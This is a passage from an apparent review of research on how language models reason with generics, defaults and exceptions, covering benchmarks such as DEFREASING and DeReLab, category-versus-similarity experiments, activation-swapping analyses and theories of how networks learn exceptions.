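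Leidinger and colleagues describe this as matching human nonmonotonic reasoning, which is surprising because they also say that people keep their belief in a generic when they meet exceptions. Some doubt is reasonable for the abstract generics. If all we know about property P is that someone said birds have it, hearing that eagles lack it is a fair reason to question the claim. But that doesn't justify the models' responses to supporting examples. When the added statement was that some kind of bird *does* have property P, agreement should have stayed at 100 percent, but it fell in every model, and in Mixtral to below 10 percent. Agreement also fell after unrelated statements, such as a remark about garden hoes, and four of the models then accepted fewer than half of the everyday generics they had accepted before. The models may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first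 answer was wrong. Whatever the cause, the models also withdrew agreement after statements that weren't exceptions, so the drop after exceptions tells us little about how they reason about exceptions.

More recent models seem to judge generics more subtly. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, rate how acceptable generics were. They compared the ratings with two factors that affect people's judgments: how common the property is within the kind, and how strongly it distinguishes the kind from others. Like people, the models generally accepted generics about a rare property more readily when it was distinctive, as carrying malaria is of mosquitoes, though the pattern was weaker than in people. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but isn't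 characteristic of them. Distinctiveness would not affect the ratings of a model that simply read a missing quantifier as "all". However, rating a generic is different from reasoning from it, and the study did not ask the models to draw conclusions about particular Canadians.

### Do irrelevant facts change the answer?

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) has the largest collection of questions about inheritance, with about 95,000 built from some 8,700 generics about animals. Each question contains a generic, a new subtype with a made-up name, and the conclusion that the subtype inherits the property. The model must then judge whether an added piece of information makes the conclusion more likely, makes it less likely or doesn't affect it. For example, the conclusion might be that Wumoxes sleep in trees, because cats sleep in trees and a Wumox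 is a cat. The added information might be that cheetahs are cats that don't sleep in trees.

Allaway and McKeown tested 12 models, none newer than 2024, and measured performance with a score called macro F1. It gives equal weight to the three possible answers, so a model can't do well by neglecting one of them. The best result was 0.64 out of 1, from Llama 3. Its percentages of correct answers are almost a mirror image of GPT-4's on several patterns:

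| Information added to "cats sleep in trees" | Right answer | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees | More likely | 100 | 1 |
| Koalas are not cats, and they sleep in trees | More likely | 94 | 0 |
| Cheetahs are cats, and they don't sleep in trees | Less likely | 94 | 78 |
| The same, where the Wumox is a cheetah | Less likely | 100 | 97 |
| Dogs are not cats, and they don't sleep in trees | No impact | 0 | 100 |
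| Cats sleep in beds | No impact | 2 | 100 |

The fourth row tests specificity. Seven of the 12 models got more than 95 percent of these questions right. But the added sentence contains the word "not", and a model could pass by treating any "not" as evidence against the conclusion. Allaway and McKeown found that most models did answer "less likely" more often when "not" was present. The row about dogs helps to expose this, because it contains plenty of negation but is irrelevant to Wumoxes. Llama 3 and a model called Hermes were nearly perfect when the Wumox was a cheetah, but got almost none of the questions about dogs right. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well on both.

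The two GPT models, however, were biased toward answering "no impact", which they did for about 60 percent of the questions. They almost never agreed that leopards sleeping in trees strengthens the case that Wumoxes do too. A logician might agree with them, because in Reiter's system the default conclusion already follows once we know that cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, and another tree-sleeping cat changes nothing. But people think the extra example strengthens the conclusion, and Allaway and McKeown took their labels from research on people. GPT-4's low overall score of 0.42 therefore partly reflects a different reading of the question.

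On a sample of 390 questions, people agreed with the official answers 79 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement was over non-members that share the property, like the koalas, and real exceptional subtypes. Agreement on everything else, including the irrelevant facts, was 96 percent, so the models' failures on irrelevant facts are the best-supported part of the result. Eight of the 12 models correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about alternative kinds such as dogs.

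Allaway and McKeown used both real and made-up subtypes in the added information to detect the influence of prior knowledge. The differences were mostly small, but GPT-4 did 34 points better with made-up exceptions than with real ones when the Wumox was simply a cat. GPT-4 may have already learned the real exceptions in training, so stating them added no information. If so, familiar animals would make a model look worse at reasoning about exceptions, although recalling facts about penguins makes it look better.

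### What happens when the evidence arrives in stages?

In practice, people often learn of an exception only after they have drawn a conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions when this happens in a conversation. Its program, DeReLab, generates a network of kinds and properties, gives the kinds invented names, and reveals the network one fact at a time. After each fact, it asks the model whether a conclusion holds, and the model answers yes, no or unknown. For example, the model might be told that tools are made of titanium, that an Atool is a kind of tool, and that a Kitylu is a kind of Atool. It should then answer yes when asked whether the Kitylu is made of titanium. If the next fact is that Atools are not made of titanium, the answer should change to no.

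The program finds the correct answer at each turn of the conversation by tracing paths through the network, much as in the inheritance diagrams of formal logic. When specificity can't settle a conflict, the correct answer is "unknown". The program can generate new networks indefinitely, so a model can't rely on memorised answers. The main test had 900 conversations and about 18,000 questions.

Some conversations concern inheritance through a hierarchy, as with the Kitylu. Others concern chains of default rules about objects, such as "red objects are generally cubic". Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes long reasoning before it answers. They looked at turns where the model had just said yes and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. These are some of the results,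 in percent:

| Model | Default chains: supporting | Default chains: defeating | Inheritance: supporting | Inheritance: defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 4 | 96 | 71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99 | 91 | 94 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98 | 31 | 92 | 62 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88 | 87 | 97 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 55 | 74 | 25 |

A model that never changed its answer would score 100 on supporting facts and 0 on defeating ones. GPT-5.1 scores close to this on default chains. Sadhu and colleagues call the gap between the two scores confirmation bias, after people's tendency to accept evidence for what they already believe and resist evidence against it.

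Some of the gap on default chains may come from how the answers were marked. The updates in these conversations break a link in the middle of a chain, but the question is about the end of the chain. Suppose red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally heavy. If we learn that a particular red object isn't cubic, we lose our reason to think it's heavy but gain no reason to think it's light. No conclusion would follow in Reiter's logic, so "unknown" would be a natural answer, but Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as one from yes to no.

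Many of GPT-5-mini's errors were probably answers of "unknown". It answered correctly after only 20 percent of defeating facts, yet where the right answer changed over a stretch of conversation, it wrongly ended on its opening answer in only 2 percent of cases. That second figure would be much higher if it had mostly kept answering "yes". GPT-5-mini also recognised 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can identify a fact's effect and then fail to act on it, but "weakened" and "unknown" are consistent answers. GPT-5.1 is a better example of a model failing to revise its answer, since it ended on its opening answer in 43 percent of the stretches where the right answer changed.

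The inheritance conversations are closer to the example of birds and penguins and avoid the problem, because the defeating fact is that a subclass lacks the property. The gaps are smaller in these conversations but still clear in most models. GPT-5.1 failed to withdraw the conclusion in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, while GPT-5-mini almost never failed.

Thinking nearly removed Qwen3-32B's gap on default chains and raised its accuracy on defeating facts in the hierarchies from 62 to 91 percent. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that chain of thought lowers accuracy, but two differences between the studies may explain the apparent conflict. Most of their models were ordinary chat models told to explain themselves, whereas Qwen3's thinking mode is built in. Their questions also take a single step, while DeReLab's require a model to keep track of many facts, which written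 notes should help with. The DeReLab test included only two thinking configurations (the other was GPT-5-mini), too few to show how general the benefit is.

DeReLab also tests whether models ignore irrelevant facts. In a branching hierarchy, a fact about one branch should not affect conclusions about a kind in a neighbouring branch. For example, the fact that penguins can't fly is no reason to doubt that robins can. In the easier conversations, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36 percent of such facts, GPT-5.1 after about 1 percent, and Gemma 4 31B after 0.3 percent. In the harder conversations, GPT-5.1 was wrong on about a fifth of these turns, mostly because it was already wrong before the irrelevant fact. These results look like progress over DEFREASING, where most models failed to treat dogs as irrelevant to Wumoxes, but the two tests use different questions, so their scores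 aren't directly comparable.

Sadhu and colleagues checked whether invented names distort the results by replacing them with real ones such as "mandolin" and changing nothing else. This made no consistent difference on default chains and unbranched hierarchies. On branching hierarchies, all seven models did better with real names, and Gemma 4 12B rose from 66 to 90 percent. Sadhu and colleagues don't regard these improvements as significant, but a gain in every model deserves more attention. The real names didn't give the answers away, so perhaps strings like "Kitylu" are harder to keep apart. Invented names prevent models from relying on recall, but they may also make a model look somewhat worse at reasoning than it is.

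### How do newer models do?

None of the three large tests of default reasoning covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The closest evidence comes from related tasks. *ABD* (February 2026) reverses the usual problem. The model receives defaults and observations that violate them, and must propose a rule describing exceptions that would reconcile the two. *ABD* tested eleven frontier models, but checking only whether the proposed rule worked soon stopped distinguishing between the stronger ones.

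*Not What You Meant* (September 2026) studies default negation, the convention that a statement counts as false if nothing establishes that it is true. The prompt specifies which version of the convention to use, but models below the frontier still don't follow it reliably because they have difficulty applying the stated rules.

Scores on nested exceptions can also change without any announcement. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that GPT-5.4 went from 96.6 to 100 percent on a set of insurance questions between March and April 2026, under the same model name and with the same prompt. (Their company sells an alternative to using language models for such decisions, and the improvement amounts to two questions out of 58.)

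### Does a three-legged dog keep its fur?

Selective blocking has had the least attention of the behaviours that would help distinguish an override from similarity. Neither DEFREASING nor DeReLab tests whether a kind that lacks one inherited property keeps another. DeReLab does test which kinds an exception affects, by checking whether it stays within its own branch of a hierarchy, but a model could pass that test and still wrongly conclude that penguins have no feathers because they can't fly.

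The remaining pattern is Kirkpatrick and Sterken's independence pattern, in which Fido is a three-legged dog and the model should still conclude that Fido is hairy. These questions make up about a fifteenth of their main score, so Claude 3 Opus, which scored 96.5 percent overall, must have answered at least roughly half of them correctly, and probably many more. But the right answer is always yes, so a model could pass by saying yes to everything, or by ignoring Fido's missing leg and simply applying "dogs are hairy". A better test would also ask whether Fido has four legs, and count a success only when the model answered no to that question and still said that Fido is hairy.

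Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored their models against the opinions of expert logicians, which ordinary people may not share. They cite experiments by Elio and Pelletier in which people often resisted applying a default to an individual already known to break another one. Such people hesitate to say that Fido is hairy, for example, if they know he is an exception to another generalization about dogs. A model that had learned this hesitation from human writing would lose marks on the test, and its mistakes could look very much like reasoning by similarity.

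## Do models pass properties down by category or by similarity?

People who hesitate to say that a three-legged dog is hairy seem to treat inheritance as a matter of degree, weaker for unusual dogs. Psychologists have argued since the late 1960s over whether people infer a member's properties from a stored hierarchy of categories or from how closely the member resembles the category. Language models could do either, and researchers can examine their internal workings as well as their answers.

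### The debate about people

In 1969 Collins and Quillian proposed that people remember categories as a network of links. "Is a" links join "Airedale" to "dog", "dog" to "mammal", and "mammal" to "animal". Each property attaches to the highest category that has it, so the network stores "breathes" only once, at "animal". This saves storage but slows recall, because someone has to follow several links to work out that Airedales breathe. The theory therefore predicts a distance effect, in which people take longer to confirm a sentence when more links separate its two terms. Quillian had also allowed for exceptions, in what he called a default hierarchy. "Flies" attaches to "bird" as a default, and "does not fly" attaches lower down, to "penguin", where it overrides the default.

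In 1974, Smith, Rips and Shoben proposed an alternative in which people store a set of features for each concept and no links between categories. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, people check whether Airedales have the features of animals. The number of levels between the two categories therefore shouldn't affect how quickly people answer, but typicality should. For example, people should confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is a bird. Later experiments almost always found effects of typicality, but found effects of the number of levels much less reliably.

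Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, suspect that people use both categories and similarity. If a friend gets a new kind of dog called a muffelet, you can infer that it probably barks, even though you have no stored features of muffelets to compare. But someone who knows a lot about killer whales may just remember that they breathe air. To remove the influence of familiar facts, the researchers taught people invented hierarchies and timed their answers. They tried coloured shapes whose features happened to form a hierarchy, nested categories of artificial bugs, and an explicit tree of new categories. Response times in these experiments did not fit the theory that people follow stored links between categories. The distance effect, in which people answer more slowly when categories are further apart in the hierarchy, appeared only when people memorised the category names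 in pairs. *Semantic Memory Redux* concludes that people can retrieve facts through a hierarchy but avoid doing so whenever possible.

Sloman tested inheritance in a 1998 paper subtitled *The myth of inheritance hierarchies*. People were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. If people relied only on "is a" links, they should have extended the property equally to both. Sloman concluded that people might be computing similarity instead of using a stored hierarchy.

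A later experiment suggests that people don't always use the category relations they know. Rajagopalan and Krishnan (2020), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Versus Similarity Relations in Known Categories*, asked 49 people questions adapted from Sloman's, such as, given that all wood is fibrous, how probable it is that all pine is fibrous. People agreed more when the question also stated that all pines are wood, but typicality still made a difference.

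### Are penguins daxable?

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) ran a version of Sloman's experiment on four small models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. They might tell a model that birds are "daxable", an invented word, and ask whether robins are daxable too.

Their material covers 44 broad categories and 1,281 narrower ones, which form 2,016 true pairs, such as toys and dolls. They also paired each broad category with as many non-members as members, half of them very similar to the category and half very dissimilar. Sloman had tested only members, so his results couldn't show whether people would also extend a property of birds to bats.

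Rodriguez and his co-authors used two measures of similarity. One, the word-sense measure, comes from the contexts in which words appear in text. The other, SPoSE, comes from experiments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. On the SPoSE measure, where 1 is the maximum, the similarity to "bird" is 0.95 for eagles, 0.92 for bees, 0.90 for pelicans and 0.82 for penguins. A model that relied only on this measure would extend a new property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins.

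The models mostly followed category membership. They favoured "yes" for members and "no" for non-members in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Rodriguez and his co-authors call this score taxonomic sensitivity and chose each model's prompt wording partly by it, so the figures are probably close to the best these models could do. The models also weren't just reacting to related nouns. When the prompt stated that birds are daxable but asked whether robins "have feps", they favoured "no" at least 83 percent of the time.

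Similarity still made a difference, as in these answers from Gemma 2 9B to prompts stating that garden tools are daxable:

| Are these daxable? | Garden tool? | SPoSE similarity | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The averages over all pairs show a similar pattern. Members mostly stayed above 0.5 even when dissimilar to the category, and non-members rarely rose above it. The exception was Llama 3, which tended to answer yes for non-members with high SPoSE similarity. Category membership seems to determine whether a model favours yes or no, and similarity seems to determine how strongly.

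Rodriguez and his co-authors also report that the correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68 for SPoSE and 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-sense measure. These correlations can partly reflect category membership, because a quarter of the pairs are non-members chosen for being dissimilar. If members and the similar non-members resembled the category equally well, a model whose answers depended only on category would still show a correlation of about 0.43. The word-sense correlations are no higher than that. The difference between similar and dissimilar members, such as shovels and hoses, is better evidence that similarity matters.

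Even that difference has another possible explanation. Sloman's subjects had agreed that penguins are birds, but Rodriguez and his co-authors took category membership from a database and didn't report asking the models about it. Gemma 2 9B gave a probability of only 0.74 that coral is daxable if sea animals are. A model that reasoned strictly by category could give the same probability if it treated coral as only probably an animal.

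The models were also less sensitive to direction than they would be if they followed a strict hierarchy, in which "is a" links pass properties down, from birds to robins. When Rodriguez and his co-authors reversed the question and asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are, the models changed their preference from "yes" to "no" in only 24 to 49 percent of pairs. "Yes" isn't always a mistake, since people also generalise upwards from examples. But the result suggests that the models responded partly to how closely two categories are related, regardless of which contains the other. The prompt's wording also mattered a lot, with a different prompt raising Gemma 2 2B's rate from 24 to 55 percent.

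### What similarity can't explain

Models respond to how strongly the prompt states a rule, as well as to the similarity between a category and its member. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, two versions of the model Qwen3-VL were most likely to conclude that "my bear" has the T9 hormone when the prompt said that "all bears" have it, less likely when it said "bears" and least likely when it said "some bears". Children aged four and adults show the same order. Similarity can't explain these differences, because "my bear" is equally similar to bears in all three cases. Only these two of the ten models passed preliminary tests of recognising categories and understanding "all" and "some", so the result may not hold for weaker models.

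Activations in the middle layers showed a matching pattern. Sentences about "every bear" were close to those about "all bears", and sentences about "certain bears" were close to those about "some bears", so meaning mattered more than exact wording. The study didn't alter the activations, so it can't show whether the models used this grouping to answer.

Invented hierarchies offer another check, because a model doesn't already know how similar a Kitylu is to an Atool. Sadhu and colleagues found something like Collins and Quillian's distance effect in their harder branching hierarchies, using confidence instead of response time because a model that answers in one word can't take longer over a difficult question. In five of the nine set-ups for which they report this measure, confidence in the right answer fell as more links separated the new fact from the kind in the question. The correlations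 were modest, between −0.16 and −0.30, and GPT-5.1 showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Confidence might fall because the model follows links one by one, or because it has to combine more sentences.

### Swapping part of an activation

Rodriguez and his co-authors used distributed alignment search, a causal intervention method developed by Geiger and colleagues, to find where a model makes the category judgement. The method starts from a hypothesis about the steps behind an answer, in this case that the model determines whether the second category is a kind of the first, checks whether both halves of the prompt name the same property, and answers "yes" only if both are true. It then searches for a part of the activations that carries the result of the category judgement.

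The search is hard because this result probably doesn't sit in any single number of an activation. Walking north-east on a map changes both the north and the east coordinate, but if you turn the map by 45 degrees, one coordinate records the whole movement. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation that does the same thing in a space with thousands of coordinates. The procedure is as follows:

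1. Take a base prompt whose answer is "no", such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are. Also take a source prompt whose answer is "yes", such as the same question about robins.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the same layer and token position in each.
3. Rotate both activations, replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotate the result back.
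4. Put the altered activation into the model and let it finish the base prompt. If the swapped coordinates carry the category judgement, the model should now answer "yes" about orchids.

In symbols, if *R* is the rotation and *m* is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep, the altered activation is

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The swapped coordinates form the subspace the method looks for. Training adjusts the rotation and the choice of coordinates, but not the model's weights, to make the model's answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. Rodriguez and his co-authors trained on 3,000 prompts and tested on about 1,000 others.

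The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of tested pairs in which the answer after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction. Sometimes the predicted answer is the same as before the swap, for instance when both prompts are about real birds. The prompts were paired at random, so about half the swaps should not change the answer, and a swap that did nothing would score about 0.5.

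A search with so many adjustable numbers might create an effect that wasn't in the model before. As a control, Rodriguez and his co-authors repeated it with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". The scores were always lower than with the real answers, which suggests that the main search found something the model already used for this task.

The effect of a swap also depended on its position in the prompt. Swaps at the first category, such as "birds", had little effect, as expected, because the model hasn't yet processed the second category at that point. Swaps at the end of the second category worked much better, at around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Swaps at the end of the prompt also worked well, but in later layers. The models therefore seem to compute the relation between the categories when they process the second one, then carry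 the result forward to the answer.

In Gemma 2 9B, the part found at the second category was also sensitive to direction. Rodriguez and his co-authors took swaps that had changed "no" to "yes" and reversed the two categories in each prompt, and only 7 or 8 percent of the swaps still produced a "yes". In Gemma 2 2B, more than 70 percent did, so the same part there seems to record little more than that two categories are related.

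### Where category and similarity disagree

A swap that works for robins and orchids could be transferring similarity, because robins are typical birds and orchids are nothing like birds. Rodriguez and his co-authors therefore took the swaps they had learned from the full mixture of pairs and tested them only on dissimilar members and similar non-members. These are the best scores for each model:

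| Model | Word-sense: all pairs | Word-sense: disagreement | SPoSE: all pairs | SPoSE: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores fell in every model, and much further with SPoSE. In another version, they trained the search only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so it could succeed by finding information about either category or similarity. Its scores then fell substantially on pairs where category and similarity conflict, in every model and at every position. They conclude that the two are entangled in the models' activations.

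That may be a stronger conclusion than the scores support. Interchange intervention accuracy compares the model's answers with the true category relations, not with the model's own judgements of them. If a model wrongly treats spears as garden tools, a swap that transfers this judgement perfectly still counts as a failure. The best scores on all pairs are within 0.04 of the models' taxonomic sensitivity without any swap, so the models' own mistakes could account for most of the failures. The fall could then be the same similarity effect that appears in the models' ordinary answers. The result would still show where in the network a judgement influenced by similarity affects the answer. But that judgement could be a single estimate of how far one thing counts as a kind of another, with no separate representations of category and similarity that could be entangled.

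The scores are also evidence that models don't pass properties down by similarity alone. A subspace that encoded only similarity would give the wrong answer on most of these pairs and should score well below 0.5, but the lowest score is 0.63. Rodriguez and his co-authors think their results cast doubt on work in which models are expected to pass down properties strictly by category, including the knowledge-editing benchmark TAXI.

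All four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and all the categories are concrete objects. More importantly for cases like penguins, the study includes no exceptions. The right answer for a category member is always "yes", so the results concern how a model passes a property down, not what might stop it from doing so.

### A little less of everything, or everything except flight?

Similarity and an override predict different patterns of inheritance. If inheritance depends on similarity to birds in general, penguins should inherit every bird property a little less than eagles do, whether the property is flight, feathers or being daxable. This is graded inheritance. An override for flight should instead produce selective blocking. To compare the two, we can calculate how much is lost for each property:

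loss(property) = P(eagles have it) − P(penguins have it)

Graded inheritance predicts a small loss for every property. Selective blocking predicts a large loss for flight and almost none for the others.

People show signs of both patterns. Strößner (2021) re-analysed an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements*. Participants rated how likely sentences were to be true, from 1 to 10. Plain sentences such as "ravens are black" averaged 8.38, compared with 7.72 for sentences with a typical adjective ("feathered ravens") and 6.88 for those with an unusual one ("jungle ravens"). This general drop seems to have little to do with the property. Other researchers found that adding "jungle" to "ravens are birds" lowers the rating by about as much, although a jungle raven has to be a bird. Even meaningless adjectives lower the ratings.

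Relevant knowledge has a much stronger effect on particular properties. Adding "inexpensive" to "limousines are long" lowered the rating by about 4 points, compared with an average of 1.5 for unusual adjectives. Strößner also tested sentences in which the adjective should block the property, such as "dirty pans are used for frying". If people inherited the property automatically and then lowered their rating, ratings of the plain sentence should still have influenced ratings of the sentence with the adjective. She found almost no influence, which suggests that a relevant fact can cancel the default completely.

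The general drop might not come from similarity. Strößner describes a proposal that people assume a speaker had a reason to mention the jungle, and so suspect that jungle ravens differ from others. This would help explain why the drop shrinks when people see the plain and modified sentences together. People make this mistake even with universal statements. Jönsson and Hampton found in *The inverse conjunction fallacy* that people often accept a statement about all sofas but not the same statement about all uncomfortable handmade sofas. A language model trained on human writing might pick up a similar habit. If its confidence that penguins have feathers falls slightly after a prompt mentions that they can't fly, the extra information alone could be the cause.

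A harder problem is that similarity can depend on the property. Rodriguez and his co-authors point out that bears and whales probably share biological properties because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might hunt in a similar way. Penguins arguably move more like seals than like eagles. A model that used a different kind of similarity for each property could therefore assign a low probability to penguins flying and a high probability to their having feathers, without overriding any property inherited from birds.

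Invented properties avoid this problem. Suppose a prompt states that birds are daxable, that birds have feps, and that torvies are birds but are not daxable. The model has no earlier knowledge that would make torvies resemble other birds in one property but not the other. A model that uses an override should still be confident that torvies have feps, while a model that uses overall similarity should be a little less confident, because torvies already differ from other birds in one way. To allow for the general drop in confidence, the experimenter would replace the exception with an irrelevant sentence of the same length and compare the results. As with the three-legged dog, the model should pass only if it also denies that torvies are daxable.

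No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made this comparison. The closest is the question about three-legged Fido in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but that paper records only "yes" or "no" answers, and a model whose confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would answer "yes" both times. Rodriguez and his co-authors measured probabilities, which would show a small drop in confidence, but they stated no exceptions.

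Researchers could extend the comparison by using distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries the category judgement, then checking what it carries when a prompt states that torvies are birds but are not daxable. If the subspace still carries "torvies are a kind of bird" when the model answers that torvies are not daxable, the exception must take effect somewhere else. If the exception weakens the category judgement, torvies should also become less likely to inherit feps.

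## How do models learn a general pattern and its exceptions?

The studies of similarity tested finished models, which had been trained on an unknown number of sentences about robins, penguins and coral. To see how a model learns that some things belong together and then learns the exceptions, researchers have to control its training text. They either invent the facts it is trained on or remove sentences from real text and train a new model on the rest.

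### Learning a family tree that no sentence states

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka and colleagues resumed the original training of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with invented facts mixed into the text. The facts described eight made-up entities at the tips of a three-level tree, which splits them into two groups of four and each group into two pairs. Entities closer together in the tree share more properties. The invented facts made up about 2 to 4 percent of the text for 5,000 training steps.

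One member of a pair, such as "bisder", also had an extra property, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". No training sentence gave this property to its partner, "ruper". The six entities outside the pair each had an extra property of their own, such as "chubbles rourly". The question was whether the model would expect ruper to chubble bragely, like its closest relative, more than it expected ruper to chubble rourly, like a distant one. The researchers call the difference the induction advantage:

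advantage = (1/|F|) Σ_f [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ_i log p(Cᵢ | f(E)) ]

E is the entity (ruper), P is its partner's extra property, and C is the set of six control properties from the other entities. F is a set of 12 sentence openings, ten of which never appeared in training, and f(E) is one of those openings with the entity's name filled in. The formula takes the log-probability of the partner's property, subtracts the average log-probability of the control properties, and averages the result over the openings. An advantage of zero means family relationships make no difference. With natural logarithms, an advantage of 1 means the model gives the partner's property about 2.7 times the probability of a typical control.

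In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the advantage became positive during training and stayed positive for as long as the invented facts continued to appear. When Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties, so the text no longer indicated which entities were related, the advantage disappeared. The models had therefore used the shared properties to infer which entities were related, although they were trained only to predict the next token.

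The tree also showed up in the activations. The researchers took the activation for each entity's name from a middle or later layer, and repeatedly paired the most similar entities and groups. This recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M, but failed on the same models before they were given the invented facts. The method always produces a balanced tree, so part of the correct shape is guaranteed. But eight names can fill such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. Like a successful probe, this doesn't show that the models used the information.

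Larger models had a smaller induction advantage when trained on the same amount of invented text. Among the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (weights), the smallest showed the strongest induction. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact so quickly that it gains little from grouping the entities, and the larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. However, each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so the models may have differed in more than size. Larger models are also usually trained on more data, which might make them generalise more. Earlier training on ordinary text seems to help, since models that had more of it before training on the invented facts showed stronger induction.

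Both the memorised facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps once training no longer included the invented sentences. Training on a new tree that regrouped the same names gradually erased the old tree, and these models learned the new tree less well than models that had never seen the old one.

A prompt could change how the models grouped entities without further training. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models so that entity A's closest relative was entity B, then gave them prompts in which A shared its properties with entity C. As the prompt repeated its list of facts, the models came to extend A's extra property to C more readily than to B. The prompt overrode a whole system of categories, whereas handling penguins requires overriding only a single property, flight.

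The experiment tests property induction, in which a model extends a property from one category member to another, and its tree has no exceptions. Sobotka and colleagues expect a noisier tree to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they haven't tested this. The results are evidence against the view that models store each fact separately, at least for the smaller models, because no sentence stated that ruper had its partner's property. Induction is weaker in larger models, which suggests that they rely more on separately stored facts. The study can't show whether models generalize from similarity or from a default attached to a category, because its categories consist entirely of shared properties.

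### Why would an exception take longer to learn?

A theory of much simpler networks predicts that activations should come to reflect such a tree. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and outputs a score for each property the item might have. It does this by multiplying the input by two tables of weights, one after the other:

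ŷ = W² W¹ x

Here x identifies the item and ŷ is the list of scores. Training compares the scores with the item's true properties and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

The authors break the training data down into "modes", each of which links a set of items to a set of properties that tend to occur together. In their example, with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. The network learns a mode of strength s in a time of roughly

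t = (τ / s) × ln(s / a₀)

where τ depends on the learning rate and a₀ is the mode's tiny strength at the start. Apart from the logarithm, a mode that is half as strong takes twice as long to learn. The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Each mode makes little progress at first, then rises quickly and levels off.

We can apply the same mathematics to an exception. Suppose that ten birds share ten properties, including flight and feathers, except that the penguin doesn't fly. This table of facts has only two modes. One says, roughly, that birds have bird properties, and it is about 11 times as strong as the other, which corrects the penguin's flight. The correction therefore takes up to 11 times as long to learn, and in the meantime the network gives these scores, where 1 means that the bird has the property and 0 means that it doesn't:

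| Bird and property | General pattern only | General pattern and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, feathers | 1.01 | 1 |
| Robin, flight | 0.92 | 1 |
| Penguin, feathers | 0.92 | 1 |
| Penguin, flight | 0.83 | 0 |

For much of its training, then, this network would treat penguins as flying birds, even though every training example about penguins contradicts this. By the end of training, it has something close to a default and an override. Removing the override would raise the penguin's score for flight back to 0.83 and lower its score for feathers only slightly. Nobody designed the network to contain rules or exceptions, so ordinary training can produce this kind of override. But a language model is far more complicated than two tables of weights, and it might not separate the default from the override so neatly.

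### Applying the rule before learning the exception

Children learning English sometimes say "goed" for "went", although adults don't say it to them. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) looked for the same kind of mistake in neural networks, using an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" reverses the order, so "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A. They then gave four pairs of instructions an irregular meaning whenever they occurred together. For example, "reverse echo A B C" now gave A B C C. Every training example that contained one of these pairs had the irregular answer.

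In the main experiment, the irregular examples were a thousandth as common as the rarer instruction in the pair. At one point in training, the Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, gave the regular answer to 88 percent of them. It had never been trained on that answer for those pairs, so it must have combined what it had learned about each instruction elsewhere. Later, it switched to the irregular answers. A convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text at a time, behaved similarly, peaking at 79 percent. A recurrent network, which processes one word at a time, peaked at 68 percent but often then gave answers that were neither regular nor irregular.

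The frequency of the exceptions strongly affected how much the networks overgeneralised. When exceptions were ten times rarer than in the main experiment, the Transformer and the recurrent network never learned them and kept giving the regular answer. When exceptions were five times more common, the networks hardly overgeneralised.

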